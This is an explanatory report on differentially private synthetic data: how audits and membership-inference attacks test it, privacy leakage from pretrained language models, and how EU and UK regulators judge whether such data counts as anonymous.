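For the first two programs, "more access" means that the attacker has the fitted model. For the GAN, it means that the attacker also tampered with the training. A hospital that tested only its published table would have seen only the zeros and been falsely reassured. Distance to the closest record did even worse as an attack, missing 9 of the 16 violations that a shadow-model attack had found.

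For PrivBayes, the audits could not measure an ε above about 6, however good the attack, because they tested only 1,000 runs on each dataset. An old version of one program added too little noise, so its true ε was about double the stated one. The audit measured 2.03 and 3.92 at stated values of 1 and 2, but did not detect the flaw at a stated value of 10. The audits are therefore least effective at the large ε values that organisations use.

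A hospital that wants more than the absence of known flaws needs a privacy proof and code that matches it. Cebere and colleagues recommend building on vetted libraries such as OpenDP, which track the sensitivity of each step automatically. Audits are still useful, because the researchers used them to discover that experts had approved a broken program. They don't take very long either. Fitting 10,000 generators took Annamalai and colleagues between 35 minutes and about 14 hours on one server, depending on the program.

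### Protecting rows instead of people

Correctly implemented DP can still protect the wrong unit of data. MOSTLY AI argues that DP is meaningful only if it covers everything from one user, and complains that some vendors apply the label to single events. This is because, as described earlier, a patient with ten admissions has ten times the ε of a single row.

*When Privacy Guarantees Meet Pre-Trained LLMs* (Maurya and Priyanshu, 2025), a conference talk, describes a published set of synthetic financial documents. They came from a language model fine-tuned with an ε of 8, with one document as the privacy unit. The originals were the annual and quarterly reports that companies file with the US financial regulator. A company files four of these a year, so over two years it contributes at least eight documents. Adding the ε for each of the eight gives the company a total of 64, a guarantee too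 weak to be useful. The same is true of an executive whose name appears in all eight. These filings are public, so the release did little harm, but a bank that did the same with customers' letters could expose private information.

Protecting whole people usually means limiting how many rows each person contributes, which Ponomareva and colleagues call contribution bounding. If a hospital keeps at most three admissions per patient, it can add just enough noise to hide three rows, instead of the largest number any patient has. But it also drops most of its sickest patients' admissions, so a study of repeated admissions based on the synthetic table would undercount them.

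### What the pretrained model already knew

As with public image generators, the ε of a fine-tuned language model doesn't cover the text its makers had already trained it on. Suppose Mrs Jones described her illness on a patients' forum, the model learned her post from the web, and the hospital's records also mention the illness. The hospital's synthetic letters might repeat her story without violating the guarantee, because they would be almost as likely to do so if the hospital had left her records out. In their test, Amin and colleagues found matches of this sort, with details from people whose records had never been in the training set.

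Sun and colleagues checked their benchmark for such overlap by searching a large public collection of web text, similar to what Llama models train on, for exact copies of its "private" documents. Even the posts about drug side effects, which researchers can get only under an agreement, had an estimated overlap of 9.5%. Collections with more overlap tended to give better synthetic text (rank correlation 0.76).

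That correlation could have other causes, so the researchers ran a controlled test with OLMo 2, a language model whose public training data included about half of the cancer research texts. As they raised the share of private texts that OLMo 2 had already seen, classifiers trained on the synthetic text improved by up to 3.4%. Published accuracy figures for DP text may be too favourable, because a hospital's letters are less likely to be on the web than the documents in a benchmark.

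The same researchers attacked the synthetic text and found that, at ε = 0.5, the attack sometimes did better than the theoretical limit. Earlier exposure, which they suggest might explain this, shouldn't, because the attack compares documents inside and outside the private data, and the pretrained model is the same in both cases. A real breach would point to an error in the software or the accounting, but the result could also be luck. The attack used 100 synthetic collections, about half of which included the target. At a false positive rate of 10%, the limit allows the attacker to detect about 8 of 50 targets, and chance could easily turn 8 into 11.

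A hospital can reduce the gap by choosing a model whose training data it can search. Maurya and Priyanshu recommend attacking the synthetic text before release, including by searching it for names, email addresses and phrases that someone could link to public records. Such a search finds personal details whatever their source, and these can't be detected from ε.

### Who bears the remaining risk

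In *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026), Sun, Schlegel and colleagues tested whether DP protects unusual documents as well as ordinary ones. Their targets were documents whose content was far from the rest, documents with rare combinations of labels, and documents picked at random. In each setting they generated 100 synthetic collections, including the target in the private data for about half of them. They then used 32 measures, such as shared phrases or similar meaning, to score how closely each collection resembled the target.

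Without DP, a fine-tuned model badly exposed the unusual documents. On three of the four datasets, the attack's best measure had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.83 and identified 34% to 61% of the targets at a false positive rate of at most 5%. With DP, at ε from 0.5 to 4, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.65, and the attack identified at most 18% of the targets.

The figures with DP are hard to interpret because the researchers picked the best of the 32 measures after seeing the results, as they acknowledge. With so few collections, an AUC typically varies by about 0.05 by chance. If the 32 measures were unrelated and no better than guessing, the best would still score about 0.6. The measures overlap, so the best score expected by chance is lower than that, but much of the apparent leakage under DP could still be luck.

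The comparison between kinds of document is more reliable, since the same selection applies to each. Unusual documents were hardly easier to attack than random ones without DP, but they were easier to attack at every ε with it. A follow-up test that compared both kinds with the same set of outside documents gave the same result. The noise therefore removed more of the measured leakage from ordinary documents than from unusual ones. This is consistent with the guarantee, which sets the same upper limit on risk for every document but allows very different risks below it.

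The audit also found that a tenth of the documents accounted for about 40% of the remaining leakage, but the exposed tenth changed from one release to the next. Random scores would be similarly concentrated. If every document's score were normally distributed noise, the top tenth would make up about 44% of the total of the positive scores. No characteristic the researchers tried, such as length or rare wording, predicted which documents would leak, so a hospital can't remove the vulnerable letters before it trains its model.

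## What regulators and reviewers accept as evidence

A hospital that publishes synthetic letters or tables must also decide whether they are still legally personal data. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so anyone may copy, combine or sell it without asking the patients. If the data isn't anonymous, the hospital needs a legal basis for sharing it, and the recipients have their own legal duties.

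Fitting the generator processes personal data either way. Under the EDPB draft on anonymisation, the hospital needs a legal basis for that step too. It must also tell patients that it will use their data this way, and it shouldn't describe the result as anonymous if people are still identifiable.

### Identifiable by whom

Data are legally anonymous if nobody can identify a person in them by means "reasonably likely to be used". The board applies this test by asking whether the information relates to a person and whether someone could identify that person. Identifying people means distinguishing them from others so that they can be treated differently, and it doesn't require a name. The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice but needn't be zero.

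The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, that whether data are personal can depend on who holds them. The same synthetic table might be anonymous for a university that keeps it on a locked server and personal for someone who knows the patients. In an earlier case about a press release, the court considered what investigative journalists could find out, because the release was meant for journalists. By the same reasoning, a table that anyone can download has to withstand attempts to identify patients by anyone who might download it, including the patients' neighbours.

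The board's example of a research institute shows that the risk of identifying a patient depends heavily on who gets the data. The institute holds a table that anyone could link to a patient if they knew the patient's sex, year of birth and shortened postcode, and that the patient was in the table. The institute concludes that nobody likely to obtain the table, even through a leak, would know who was in it. That argument doesn't work for the Simulacrum, because anyone who knows that a neighbour in England had cancer also knows the neighbour is in the registry behind it.

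Access rules help, but the board doesn't think they make data anonymous by themselves. A legal ban on identifying people usually counts as a barrier, unless there is evidence that people ignore it. A contractual ban, such as the one in the agreement that N3C's users sign, can only supplement technical protection.

The European Commission wants to write the relative approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under one sentence of the proposal, information would not become personal for its holder merely because a later recipient could identify someone. Under the board's draft, by contrast, if a holder is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who may be able to identify people, the data are personal for that transfer, and indirectly for the holder as well. Commentators in the National Law Review defend the Commission's proposal but accept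 that the sentence about later recipients may be unclear enough to weaken data protection. The outcome matters to a hospital that gives a synthetic table to a university that intends to publish it.

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), requires the risk of identification to be "sufficiently remote". Its *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* recommends starting with a "motivated intruder" test, in which the hospital imagines someone who wants to identify people in the data. According to the law firm Boyes Turner, this intruder is reasonably competent, has access to resources such as the internet, and may question people who know the patient.

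An attacker who trains 1,000 shadow models needs little more than published software and a rented server, and the EDPB considers most documented techniques feasible on ordinary hardware. It also expects AI agents to cut the time and cost of running attacks and of gathering background information about people. A table that is anonymous when a hospital publishes it can therefore become personal data later, when the hospital can no longer recall the copies.

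### Singling out, linkability and inference

European guidance has named three risks since 2014. Under the board's new draft, each risk becomes a test, and data that pass all three are anonymous. Data that fail one need further analysis and may still be anonymous.

The test for singling out is whether any combination of values in the data belongs to only one person. Linkability is the risk that someone joins the data to other information about the same person. The ICO's example is the film ratings by 500,000 subscribers that Netflix published in 2006, believing they were anonymous. Researchers matched the ratings with reviews on a public film website, identified some known users, and uncovered their apparent political preferences.

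The board tests for inference by asking whether someone can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion from the data. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests, depends on the data, and isn't available from general knowledge or facts about the population. For example, a bank might learn from an anonymised loan table that people with certain characteristics rarely repay, and then refuse a new applicant who has them. The loan table can still pass despite this harm, because the applicant was never in it. The board discusses synthetic data under this test because a synthetic table preserves correlations from the real one.

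### From legal risks to attacks

These tests don't specify which experiment a hospital should run, so Ganev and De Cristofaro match each risk with a type of attack. If the attack succeeds, that is evidence that the hospital hasn't dealt with the risk.

| Legal risk | Matching attack | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Singling out | Differencing | Looks for outputs that are oddly specific or keep recurring, then checks whether the model or its privacy scores change when one person's record is added |
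| Linkability | Membership inference | Tells whether a known record was in the training data |
| Inference | Attribute inference | Deduces an unknown field better than he could if the person had been left out |
| All three | Reconstruction | Recovers whole training records |

The match is loosest for linkability, because a membership attack connects a record to the training data, whereas the Netflix researchers connected records in two separate databases. Ganev and De Cristofaro acknowledge that their choice is only a proxy, and that a generator that resists differencing could still produce a row with someone's unique combination of values.

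Giomi and colleagues' Anonymeter tests linkability more literally and generally gives very low risk estimates. Ganev and De Cristofaro cite research in which this measure barely detected leakage, even from generators that were clearly not private. Yet the ICO lists Anonymeter among its resources for assessing identifiability. Two hospitals using the same generator could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same legal risk if they chose different tests.

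Ganev and De Cristofaro conclude that generation alone doesn't address any of the three risks. They argue that properly applied DP can reduce all three enough for a model and its output to count as anonymous in suitable contexts. They rely on Cohen and Nissim's mathematical treatment of singling out, attack studies in which DP reduced leakage, and formulas like the one from Kulynych and colleagues, which bounds the success of several attacks at once.

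But they set no maximum ε, and they note that real deployments mostly use values between 1 and 20. In the upper half of that range, their legal conclusion depends on attacks having failed so far, which is the kind of evidence they criticise elsewhere.

They think similarity metrics are unlikely to meet the standard, because these metrics don't specify an attacker and describe average records. Regulators, who have no product to sell, have made related points. They quote the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which has noted that distance-based metrics alone don't address every privacy concern in synthetic data. Under the EDPB draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every person in it, so an attack that works on a single individual can be enough to fail. A score based on the 5th percentile of distances can't show that the likelihood is insignificant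 for everyone.

### Official texts on synthetic data and DP

Under the board's 2024 opinion on AI models, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Ganev and De Cristofaro report that the opinion asks assessors to consider direct access to the model and state-of-the-art attacks such as membership inference and reconstruction. But the opinion doesn't explain how these attacks relate to the three legal risks, or what prior knowledge assessors should assume the attacker has. Zhao and colleagues add that European regulators insist on judging each case separately but rarely require anyone to run attacks or state a numerical limit on risk.

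In its guidance on privacy technologies, the ICO (2023) says that whether synthetic data is anonymous depends on whether someone can infer the original personal information from it. To protect unusual people, the ICO suggests removing outliers or generating the data with DP, though only DP bounds the privacy loss. The ICO also accepts less noise in a secure research setting than for a public release. It warns that some purposes, such as detecting fraud, depend on the outliers, so an organisation may find no acceptable balance between privacy and usefulness.

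The same guidance doesn't treat DP as automatic anonymisation either. It tells organisations to choose ε case by case, considering how sensitive the information is, how many people are in the data and how many queries they expect, and to adjust it until the remaining risk is remote. It also mistakenly calls DP "a property of a dataset or database" when it is a property of the procedure, which could mislead a buyer.

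The ICO's newer anonymisation guidance dates from March 2025, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Under the guidance, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that sharing apparently anonymous data won't disclose personal data, and it must document its decision. It doesn't have to guard against every theoretical possibility. The ICO is reviewing the guidance because of a data law passed in June 2025.

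The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) is most favourable to synthetic data as a means of data minimisation, the duty to use no more personal data than necessary. Its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) advise developers to consider synthetic data before they collect personal data from the internet, and to replace real data with it afterwards where feasible. The guidelines list anonymisation as a separate option, which fits the modest claim that synthetic data reduces exposure.

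In the US, the guidelines that NIST finalised in 2025 help buyers judge a DP claim but don't decide whether data are personal in law. State law can be much more permissive. According to Zhao and colleagues, a 2024 Utah statute classifies synthetic data as non-personal if it lacks direct identifiers, without any assessment of what someone could infer from it. They point out that such exemptions also remove people's rights to see, correct or delete the data. If their description is right, the statute would exempt the census table in which one person's native country, "Holland-Netherlands", kept reappearing, because the table contains no names. In the EU, that table would probably count as personal data if someone could learn from the value that a particular person was in the data and use that against them.

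### No regulator appears to have set a legal ε

None of these texts sets a value of ε that separates personal from anonymous data. Ganev and De Cristofaro report that researchers, policymakers and regulators haven't agreed on such a value or on a maximum acceptable success rate for attacks.

The closest thing to a threshold is in a footnote in the EDPB draft about comparing releases made with and without a person's record. The board asks whether the data would change someone's belief about the person significantly, enough that "an action could turn" on it. It gives no numerical limit for the difference between releases.

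That standard depends on who is acting. With ε = 1, an insurer's belief that Mrs Jones has an illness could rise from 1% to at most 2.7%. A journalist probably wouldn't publish a story on that basis, but an insurer that sets premiums by formula might charge her more. A fixed ε would not account for this difference, or for how many people have access to the data and what else they know, both of which the law requires the hospital to consider.

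The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) is also reluctant to let one approved solution serve as a model for others. In 2026 the Commission proposed measures for anonymising the Google search data that EU competition rules oblige Alphabet to share with rival search engines. The board's chair, Talus (2026), warned on its behalf that the measures might not be enough to anonymise data in other cases. The board's draft on anonymisation was open for comment until 30 October 2026 and isn't final.

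### The case that a worst-case bound asks for too much

Some lawyers and risk specialists think that synthetic data should usually count as anonymous. Ganev and De Cristofaro mention legal scholars who hold that view, and others who doubt that data should count as personal if it has no link to an individual in the training set. In SYNTHIA's *Navigating the Grey Zone*, an April 2026 interview, Vibeke Binz Vallevik of DNV, a risk management company, said that synthetic data can "very often" be considered anonymous. She and her colleague Serena Elizabeth Marshall argued that it only has to be "anonymous enough", not perfectly anonymous.

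They would judge a release by an attacker's opportunity (what other information he can get), motivation (what the data are worth to him) and effort (the time, money and skill he needs). Vallevik objects to assuming, as the DP guarantee in effect does, that the attacker has access to all possible data. Marshall said that uncertainty makes institutions hesitate to share synthetic data, and that clearer thresholds from regulators would help.

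The law doesn't require a worst-case bound. The EDPB lets an organisation ignore differences in what attackers can do and ask only whether identification is possible at all, but this stricter test is voluntary, and failing it doesn't prove that the data are personal. A generator without DP can therefore produce anonymous data, and the lack of DP is not proof of a legal violation.

Many successful attacks would also fall short of identification in the legal sense, which requires an attack to be reliable enough for someone to treat a particular person differently. If the best output-only attack in the contest on bank transactions were applied to a whole town, it would be wrong about almost everyone it flagged, so it would be too unreliable to act on. The attack on the Texas hospital patient with very high charges could meet the standard, because it was almost always right.

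The EDPB cautions that a realistic risk assessment shouldn't count on attackers lacking motivation, because motives are hard to prove, change over time and don't matter in an accident. The data's value to an attacker is relevant only because it could justify the cost of an attack. Since every person in the table must be protected, the assessment has to cover the most unusual patients, whose exposure is the hardest to predict. The board also recommends a safety margin, because attackers may become more capable after the assessment.

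A formal bound gives a safety margin against future attacks without anyone having to predict which ones will become practical. Without a formal bound, the hospital must keep checking whether its old assessment still holds. The ICO expects organisations to keep their conclusions under review. This is feasible for data in a secure system, but of little use for a table that thousands of people have already downloaded.

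### What a research paper should have to show

Conference reviewers have no legal test to apply, and their conferences give them little guidance on privacy claims about synthetic data. Zhao and colleagues propose a rule, the Minimum Privacy Claim Standard, in a position paper published at ICML in 2026. Authors would first state whether they use synthetic data as a rule of thumb for reducing exposure or as evidence that people are protected. Authors who choose the rule of thumb need no further justification. Those who claim protection must give three things:

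- a threat model, meaning the attacker they have in mind and what they prevent him from learning;
- the scope, meaning which risks the claim covers and which it leaves open;
- at least one kind of evidence, such as a DP guarantee with its ε, an audit based on attacks, or a breakdown of risk by group.

To meet the standard for its table, the hospital might specify an attacker who has only the published rows and a patient's age, sex and postcode. It might also state that the guarantee covers each patient's whole record but not illnesses that relatives share, and report ε = 1 with a δ of one in a million. Anyone could then dispute the claim, for example by showing that the software reads column ranges from the private data.

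Zhao and colleagues answer three objections. They largely accept the first, that synthetic data is a practical way to reduce exposure. Their only complaint is that authors and readers increasingly treat a rule of thumb as proof.

Another objection is that every evaluation in machine learning is incomplete, so it is reasonable to treat synthetic data as safer than real data if nobody has found memorised records. Zhao and colleagues accept that such results are informative, but they object when researchers treat the question as settled and stop mentioning what remains uncertain. Successful attacks on tables that had passed similarity tests support their position.

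Others would accept clear disclosure of what the synthetic data does and doesn't protect against as enough. Zhao and colleagues partly agree, but argue that disclosure can't establish which risks have fallen, or by how much. A researcher can honestly describe a defence that is weak. If authors reject verification altogether, Zhao and colleagues suggest presenting synthetic data only as a way to widen access, with no privacy claim.

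The standard's weak point is that it accepts any one kind of evidence. An author could comply by reporting an AUC of 0.50 from a single membership attack on randomly chosen records, even if the generator reveals every outlier. Another could comply by stating an ε of 1,000. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting risk separately for rare groups and warn that the small failure probability δ may fall on those people, but they don't require authors to address either point. Reviewers would still have to judge whether the evidence is strong enough for the claim, though they would at least see both.
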